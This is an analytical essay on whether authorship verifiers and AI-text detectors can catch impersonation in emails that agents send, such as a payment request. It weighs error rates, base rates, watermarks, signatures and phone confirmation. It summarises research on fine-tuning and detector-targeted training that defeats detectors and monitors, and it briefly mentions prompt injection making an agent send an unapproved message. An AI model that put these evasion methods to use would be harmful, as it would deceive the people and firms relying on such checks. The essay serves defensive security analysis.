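Human judgments and software results differed sharply in a study of literary imitation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw a human and a machine imitation beside the original passage and chose which imitation was closer to the author's style.

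When the models worked from prompts, general readers chose the human and machine imitations about equally often, but readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human ones. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of these machine passages.

For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works. The trained readers now had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the machine's imitation for style, and the general readers had an 80% chance. Pangram flagged only 3% of the passages from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged none of them, though it had caught 91% of the passages from prompted models.

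That 3% is one text out of 30, with one passage per fine-tuned model, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The drop from 97% is still far too large to be chance. But the study tested only AI-text detectors, not an authorship verifier. The models were also compared with other imitators, so winning shows that they came closer to the author than the others did, not that they could pass as the author.

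Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including generating a novel's length of text, so money is a small obstacle. The amount of writing required may be a larger one. Fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting, according to a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). Chakrabarty and colleagues found that authors with more text were no easier to imitate, but they trained every model on a published author's complete works. *IMPersona* trained models on private messages and found that performance improved with more examples, but 500 examples were only enough to match the best prompted model.

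Fine-tuning also weakened detection of short texts. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people's accuracy at telling AI tweets from human ones fell from 61.2% for an ordinary model to 53.9% for a fine-tuned one. Participants expected AI tweets to be formal, grammatical and full of emojis and hashtags, so they misjudged the fine-tuned model's tweets. Automatic detectors' accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points for the model that was hardest to detect.

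#### When the imitation varies more than the author

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* that training on one author can reverse the difference between human and AI text that many detectors rely on. They trained three open models on passages by each of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had them continue the openings of other passages by the same author. They then tested seven detectors that use measures such as word probabilities and need no training examples.

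Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT, had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary text by ChatGPT. On literary imitations by the model Qwen3-4B, its AUC was 0.09, so it rated the real passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of comparisons. Reversing its scores would have made it accurate here, but whoever ran the detector would have to know in advance that the text was this kind of imitation.

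Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to diversity. They estimated each text's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its words spread out when a model represents them as points. In general text, this averaged 10.0 for human writing and 6.6 for machine writing. It averaged 12.0 for passages by Austen and 13.1 for imitations of her by the model Phi-4. Sentences showed the same reversal. A monitor that treated low diversity as a sign of AI would therefore have tended to flag Austen's passages rather than the imitations.

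That comparison covers 150 passages by one author and a single model, and it measures diversity within each text, not variation between texts. The models were also base models, which had not had the preference training that seems to cause much of the usual loss of variety. But the reversal also appeared with GPT-4o, which is not a base model. When it imitated bloggers from one to three sample posts, the seven detectors had an average AUC of 0.40, again worse than guessing.

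A detector could still recognize an imitator's output if it had been trained on examples of it. A neural network trained on the literary imitations reached an AUC above 0.99 on new ones of the same kind, but only 0.68 on the blogs. A monitor could train a detector on its own imitations of Ellen, but the detector might do poorly against an impersonator who used another model or method.

### Style after training against a detector

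An impersonator could also train a model to avoid detection. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tests whether such training also changes a model's underlying style. The researchers trained three open models to prefer responses that a chosen detector rated as more human, then ran several detectors on Reddit comments the models wrote. Two of these detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, rely on word probabilities. Another, StyleDetect, compares a text's style embedding with those of 100 texts by the unmodified model.

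| Training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The figures are AUCs. Training against Fast-DetectGPT defeated both probability-based detectors, but even training against StyleDetect barely affected StyleDetect. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no general human style for a model to move towards, because each person writes differently. A model that learns only to sound less like a machine may therefore not match any real person's style.

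The 100 examples gave StyleDetect an advantage, since a monitor often won't know which model an impersonator used. But they don't fully explain the result. A detector that had the same examples but compared meaning instead of style averaged an AUC of 0.73 across all the evasion methods, compared with 0.95 for StyleDetect. StyleDetect also performed well when its examples came from other models.

One existing rewriting tool lowered StyleDetect's AUC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' AUC from 0.79 to 0.92. Changing the style made the wording easier to detect, so using both kinds of detector together would be harder to defeat than using either alone.

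Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter to imitate specific people while avoiding detection. It evaded all nine detectors tested when each was given only one text. Detection recovered when they averaged a detector's scores over many texts. On blogs, where the rewriter had no training, five texts were enough (roughly 500 tokens at the study's average length). On Reddit, where it had been trained, it stayed hard to detect with up to 50 comments (roughly 2,900 tokens).

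These tests checked whether a source was a machine, not whether it was a particular person. The human evaluation data contained only one text per author, so each group of texts probably mixed many people's styles. A series of messages that all imitate Ellen could be easier or harder to detect.

### Why more messages help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, explain mathematically why detection improves with more texts. They were answering an argument that detection becomes impossible as machine writing approaches human writing. The total variation distance between two sources, *δ*, is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing any particular kind of text. If 30% of an imitator's emails are careful and 40% of Ellen's are, *δ* is at least 0.1.

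For a single text, every possible test satisfies

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − *δ*

With *δ* at 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, hardly better than the 100% that comes from guessing. But if a monitor has *n* independent texts from the same source, small differences accumulate. A standard inequality guarantees that for the best possible test

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≤ exp(−*nδ*²/2)

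When *δ* is 0.1, 600 texts bring the total below 5%. When *δ* is 0.05, the same guarantee requires 2,400. In Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the number of texts needed also grows with 1/*δ*², so halving the difference between the sources quadruples the number.

Some differences can be detected with far fewer texts. Suppose that one in ten imitations contains a construction Ellen never uses. Then *δ* is again at least 0.1, but the chance that 30 independent imitations all avoid the construction is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Features that never appear in a person's writing can therefore be more useful than features that an imitator uses slightly too often, though a monitor needs a large archive to be confident that a feature never appears.

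The theory depends on two demanding conditions, the first of which is that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts and find that the number of texts needed rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the groups of related texts. As a rough guide, if the scores of 20 messages in one conversation have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as the average of three independent messages.

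The best possible test also requires knowing the exact probability of every text under both sources. A real monitor has to estimate Ellen's habits from her archive and may have no examples from the imitator. The imitator can also change between messages, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed source.

In the experiments, paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still improved as the texts got longer, in line with the general trend. Judging two texts together instead of one raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.97, which looks too good. If the scores were normally distributed, averaging two independent ones would raise the AUC to only about 0.81, so the way the researchers formed the pairs may have contributed to the gain.

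In practice, a monitor is limited by how many messages the impersonator has to send. Posing as Ellen for months leaves plenty of messages to compare, but getting one payment approved may take only a single email. Neither the theory nor Rivera Soto and colleagues' results give much reason to think a monitor could detect an impersonator from one email.

### Cheap cues and costly ones

The cues differ greatly in how much of Ellen's writing an impersonator would need to defeat them.

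| Cue | What defeating it seems to require |
|---|---|
| Polished tone, stock phrases, typical AI punctuation | A few samples, or none |
| Low diversity within a text | Often nothing, since prompted imitations can already exceed the person's diversity |
| Wording that a detector finds too predictable | Training against the detector, or on one author's writing |
| The model's own style in a single text | Samples of the person's writing and specialised training |
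| The person's combination of habits across many texts | Probably a large archive of their writing |

It is harder to say how well low within-author spread would hold up as a check, because none of these studies measured it. Fine-tuning on Ellen's emails could restore much of the missing variation, since it trains the model to show each of her habits as often as she does. To vary as she does, the model would also need enough examples to learn when she writes a hurried reply and when she writes a careful one. Five hundred messages might show how often she writes each kind, but include only a few to a supplier she is angry with.

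## What do the error rates mean for checking who is behind an agent's messages?

Suppose Priya now has an agent that reads her email and can pay invoices, and it receives the message about the Hendricks payment from Ellen's address. It has to pay, refuse or ask someone first. Agents like this are already cheap. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They also connect to the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). Ellen may have an agent too, so one program may be writing to another.

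Priya's agent could run an authorship verifier on the message before acting. Whether that helps depends on both how accurate the verifier is and how rare impersonation is.

### How many alarms would be false

By the earlier estimate from Gupta and Ishihara's figures, their threshold of 0.2648 would accept about 7% of texts by other people. In the same figures, the threshold is 0.96 standard deviations above the average same-author distance, so it would also reject about 17% of a person's own texts if the distances are normally distributed with equal spread.

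Suppose Priya's firm checks 10,000 messages, of which 10 are impersonations. The verifier would raise about 1,700 false alarms. It would catch about 7 of the impersonations if they were as good as Gemini 3 Pro's, and nearly all if they were like the other models'. At best, about one alarm in 170 would be real.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed impersonations. The table is based on the assumption that the ten impersonations are no closer to the target's style than another reviewer's texts would be.

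| Threshold | Genuine messages rejected | False alarms | Impersonations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.265 | 17% | 1,690 | 9.3 of 10 |
| 0.300 | 7.3% | 730 | 8.4 of 10 |
| 0.350 | 1.5% | 150 | 6.2 of 10 |
| 0.416 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.6 of 10 |

Against some models, the highest threshold would do better than the table suggests. For four of Gupta and Ishihara's six models, the average imitation was more than 0.43 from its samples, farther apart than two strangers' reviews usually are. But a verifier that catches only such texts is probably detecting traits of machine writing, and it would also flag an agent that Ellen had authorised.

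The 17% figure may be somewhat too high. If the two sets of distances had the same spread, the best threshold would be midway between the averages, at 0.284. Gupta and Ishihara's threshold is lower, which suggests that same-author distances vary less than different-author ones.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 other verifiers, all neural models, on texts in ten languages. It reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. The best model's rate was 7.6%, which would mean about 760 false alarms and 9 correct detections in the same 10,000 messages.

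Even this figure is probably optimistic for an office. AuthBench's different-author pairs include texts in different languages and genres, while Ellen and Tom both write in English about the same invoices. AuthBench also has a harder task, finding another text by the same author among about 21,800 candidates. The best model placed one in its top five only 25.8% of the time, and the best result for product reviews was 11.9%. On the Enron emails, Zeng and Nini's figures imply that LUAR accepted at least 41% of genuine messages by other employees.

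A test for low variability would raise false alarms too. If the firm divided its 10,000 messages into 500 sets of 20 and tested each set at the 5% level, about 25 genuine sets would fail, while the ten impersonations would be too few to fill one set.

### Starting odds and the cost of each error

Bayes' rule combines the evidence from a text with how common impersonation is:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

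The starting odds are 999 to 1 that the named sender wrote any given message at the firm. The verifier rejects 17% of genuine messages and 93% of messages by other people, so a rejection multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.17/0.93, or about 0.18. After a rejection, the odds are still about 180 to 1 that the message is genuine.

The starting odds also depend on what the message asks for. If one in 20 urgent requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, the odds that such a request is genuine are only 19 to 1. The same rejection then lowers them to 3.4 to 1. That is a 23% chance of fraud, which is well worth a phone call to check.

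The costs of the two errors determine where to set the threshold. If a phone call reliably settles the matter, the agent should ask for one whenever

likelihood ratio < (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection) / starting odds

Suppose a false rejection costs $5 of someone's time and a false acceptance costs the whole payment. For a $20,000 payment and starting odds of 999 to 1 in Ellen's favour, the right-hand side is about 4, so the agent should ask unless the style evidence favours Ellen by more than 4 to 1. For a $200 payment, it is 0.04, so the agent should ask only if the evidence is more than 25 to 1 against her. Under the normal distributions above, these ratios correspond to distances of 0.244 and 0.377.

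An agent with no style evidence would use a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would call about the larger payment and make the smaller one without calling. That is already a sensible policy. Checking style would avoid about three-quarters of the calls about genuine large payments, since 75% of genuine texts fall within 0.244. But this relies on a ratio that compares Ellen with another human reviewer. If a model that has read her emails is a more likely impostor, the ratio overstates the evidence in her favour, and the agent would skip calls it should make.

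### What several messages add

A monitor can average the distances of several messages from the same address. If each distance has a standard deviation of *σ* and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* distances is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

With five independent messages, the false rejection rate falls from 17% to 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.5 between messages, it falls only to about 11%, and no number of messages would bring it below 8.7%. Some correlation is unavoidable because the monitor compares every message with the same known texts. If Ellen's archive consists mostly of monthly reports, her hurried replies will all look unlike her because they differ from the reports.

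Averaging can also hide a single impersonation. Suppose Ellen wrote four of the five messages, with a typical distance of 0.197, and a stranger wrote the fifth, at 0.371. The average distance is 0.232, within the threshold. If the distances are independent, the pooled check would flag the five messages only about 15% of the time, although a check on the fifth message alone would catch it 93% of the time. Pooling is therefore suited to detecting a takeover that lasts months, as in the Starbuck case, but works badly for detecting one fraudulent request in a genuine conversation.

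Multiplying likelihood ratios exaggerates the evidence if the messages are correlated. If twenty messages each favour Ellen by 3 to 1, multiplying gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the twenty messages provide only as much evidence as about 1.9 independent ones, or about 8 to 1.

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* describes the same problem inside a single text. LambdaG adds up the evidence from every token as if each were independent, so a repeated habit counts in full every time. One raw score for newspaper articles exceeded 3,300, on a scale where 4 means 10,000 to 1. The paper proposes multiplying the score by the share of words that occur only once in the text, which lowers it most for repetitive writing. This adjustment did better than ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests, and it needs no separate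 calibration texts. The paper argues that it should also limit how much an impersonator gains by repeating a feature he has noticed, as Starbuck did.

### Short messages

Gupta and Ishihara's reviews were about 700 words long, while Ellen's message has 16 words. In AuthBench, the best equal error rate rose as texts got shorter, from 4.8% for more than 500 tokens to 6.0% for 101 to 500, 7.8% for 11 to 100, and 10.4% for 10 or fewer.

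A threshold that works on long texts can fail badly on short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of this effect for AI-text detectors whose score is an average over tokens. An average over fewer tokens varies more by chance, so more human texts cross the line. If the average human score does not depend on length, the share of human texts flagged at *n* tokens is

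1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀))

Here *n*₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, *z* is the threshold's distance from the average human score at that length, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A threshold that flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens has a *z* of 1.645. At 50 tokens, it would flag 1 − Φ(0.82), or about 21%.

Janga and Zhan set a threshold for the detector Binoculars that should flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. It flagged 24% at 20 tokens, roughly the length of Ellen's message, and 29% at 10. A simpler detector based on word probabilities flagged only 1% at 10 tokens. The opening words of any text are hard to predict, so all very short texts look human to this detector.

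Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false alarm rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 13% of machine texts at 20 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector give no verdict at lengths where it would catch too few machine texts, and they recommend against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Newer commercial detectors may do better, but a 16-word message still gives them little text to analyze. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) similarly reports that the human texts a detector flagged as AI averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it judged correctly.

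### Changing habits and second languages

People's writing habits also change. Mikros describes a theory by Nini in which an idiolect is a series of grammars that develops throughout a person's life. If an out-of-date archive raised the average distance of Ellen's genuine messages by 0.03, the estimated false rejection rate would rise from 17% to 30%. Updating the archive would help, but a monitor that automatically added every accepted message would also add any impersonation it had missed, and the impersonator's next message would then look more like Ellen's.

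Mikros reports that AI-text detectors have high false positive rates for people who write in English as a second language. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 test by Park, Jeong and Kim of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, in which the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of human texts as AI-written, depending on the detector.

Authorship verification should be fairer, because it compares people with their own earlier writing. It can still make mistakes if the texts by other people that it uses for comparison are all by native English speakers. A construction that many Polish speakers use in English would then look like one Polish employee's personal habit, and the verifier might accept a Polish colleague's message as hers.

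A firm-wide error rate can hide differences between staff. In Janga and Zhan's tests, the same threshold at 50 tokens flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news articles. A firm would need to measure false rejections separately for each group of staff, and ideally for each person.

### Genuine messages written with AI

Ellen's own messages may look unlike her because a chatbot polished them. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. The meaning stayed almost the same, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% where the drop was statistically significant. The variance rose, however, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

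The same researchers tested how well classifiers could guess personal traits from other people's texts before and after rewriting. For age group, the F1 score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. For gender, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, compared with about 0.50 from guessing. Rewriting weakened the signs of who wrote a text but didn't remove them. These tests concerned broad traits and variation across many people, so they don't show how often a verifier would reject one person's polished emails.

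More recent models also change different writers' prose in similar ways. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal narratives. All three used fewer function words, such as "of" and "but", fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and more elaborate punctuation. Burrows' Delta and similar methods depend heavily on function words, so these revisions change the features they measure.

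*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* comes closest to Ellen's situation. Its 81 participants edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, not just towards human writing in general, but the results were still closer in style to AI text than to the participants' unaided writing. The participants nevertheless felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. Ellen might therefore send an edited draft without realising that a verifier would reject it.

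A later study of the same participants, *Beating the Style Detector* by Maier and colleagues, suggests how large the effect could be. On average, the AI drafts that participants edited were 0.155 further in LUAR distance from their unaided writing than their other unaided texts were. That is nearly as large as the 0.175 gap between same-author and different-author product reviews. If AI drafting moved emails by 0.155 on the scale for reviews, the verifier would reject about 89% of the AI-drafted emails. If one in five of the firm's genuine messages began as an AI draft, false alarms would rise from about 1,700 to 3,100. These figures are only illustrative, because the reviews were much longer than the participants' texts.

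The firm could add AI-assisted emails to each person's known texts. This would reduce the false alarms, but the verifier would also accept more messages from anyone using the same chatbot, because the chatbot's drafts resemble one another even after different people edit them.

### Authorised and unauthorised agents

A more accurate verifier would reduce most of these errors, but it still could not distinguish an authorised agent from an impersonator with the same model, settings, instructions and samples. Their emails have the same distribution, so a monitor that rejects 95% of the impersonator's emails will also reject 95% of the authorised agent's, and collecting more emails doesn't help.

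In practice, Ellen's authorised agent and an impersonator may use different models or prompts, and a monitor could learn what the authorised agent's emails usually look like. An impersonator who finds out which service Ellen uses can remove much of that difference.

Ellen's real agent can also send a message she never approved. It might misunderstand her, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email it reads (prompt injection). The message would still come from the usual account and model, in the usual style, so comparing styles wouldn't reveal the problem.

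### Checks that do not depend on style

Other checks can establish some of what style can't.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain signature | The company's mail system sent these exact words | Who was using the account |
| Personal signature | Someone with Ellen's key signed these exact words | Whether it was Ellen |
| Agent credential | Ellen gave this agent certain permissions | Whether she approved this message |
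| Watermark | A particular model probably wrote the text | Who asked for it, and whether they had permission |
| Confirmation by another channel | The person who answered approves this request | Whether that person is Ellen |

A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing even one word makes the check fail. In DKIM, a common system for email, the mail server signs on behalf of the whole domain, which is the part of Ellen's address after the @. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use DKIM since 2024. It helps against a stranger who forges her address, but Starbuck's emails would have passed because he was using his wife's real account.

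Systems such as S/MIME and OpenPGP let people sign messages with a personal key, though few use them for everyday email. A personal signature is stronger evidence that Ellen approved a message, but only if her agent can't use the key.

Agents commonly receive an access token, a credential that lets a program use an account within set limits without knowing the password. Forlini notes that what a Dot can do depends on the accounts its user connects. But permission to send email is very broad and doesn't show that Ellen wants the Hendricks invoice paid. A signed mandate could be more specific. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a statement of what an agent may buy. A similar mandate for office payments could name the supplier, the maximum amount and an expiry date, and Priya's agent could check it without judging the email's wording.

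A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's software puts into the model's text. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the probability of getting at least 70 green tokens out of 100 by chance is about 1 in 25,000. For at least 14 out of 20, the same proportion, it is about 1 in 17.

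Short messages are therefore a problem for watermarks too. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 analysis of Google's SynthID-Text watermark in which Omidi, Dong and Wang warn that the usual normal approximation may fail on short texts. For the 20 tokens above, that approximation gives 1 in 27 instead of 1 in 17. An impersonator can also choose a model without a watermark, so a missing watermark shows very little. If Ellen's authorised agent uses a watermarked model, its messages will carry the same mark as an impersonator's.

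Confirming the request through another channel comes closest to answering Priya's question, because it checks this particular payment. Her agent should use a phone number or app the firm already has on record, never contact details from the message, and should make sure a person answers. If Ellen's agent handles her chat messages as well as her email, a confirmation in Teams adds nothing because the agent would be confirming its own request.

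### Using style to prompt a check, or not at all

Style can still help people decide which messages to confirm. In the example of 10,000 messages, calling about the 1,700 that the verifier rejects would catch 7 to 10 of the 10 impersonations. Calling about 1,700 messages chosen at random would catch fewer than two. Style can also raise suspicion when someone has taken over a real account and their messages would pass both domain signature and access token checks. This happened with the Starbuck emails. A phone call to Debbie would have exposed them much sooner, because no one could have reached her.

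One argument against using style at all is the time the calls would take. At two minutes each, 1,700 calls would take about 57 hours, and people who answer hundreds of false alarms may start approving requests without really checking. If only 60 of the 10,000 messages asked for money to go to a new account, staff could confirm all 60 in two hours and catch any impersonation among them, however well it matched the person's style.

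An accepted message can be more dangerous than a false alarm. If staff took acceptance as proof and skipped the call, the firm would be less safe than if it had no verifier. The verifier accepts about 83% of genuine messages, but it also accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, so a genuine message is only about 2.6 times as likely to be accepted as one of those imitations.

The check also requires an archive of everyone's writing. Someone who stole it could use it to prompt or even fine-tune a model to impersonate any employee. People who write irregularly or use AI to draft their emails would also face more false alarms.

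Firms would have even less reason to use a rejection as evidence against an employee. Mikros explains that US federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An average error rate measured on long product reviews is a poor guide to the error rate for one person's short emails.

An agent can therefore justify using style to add a check, but not to skip one. Priya's agent could ask for a call about a small payment because the wording looked wrong, but it should still ask for a call about a large payment when the wording looks exactly like Ellen's.
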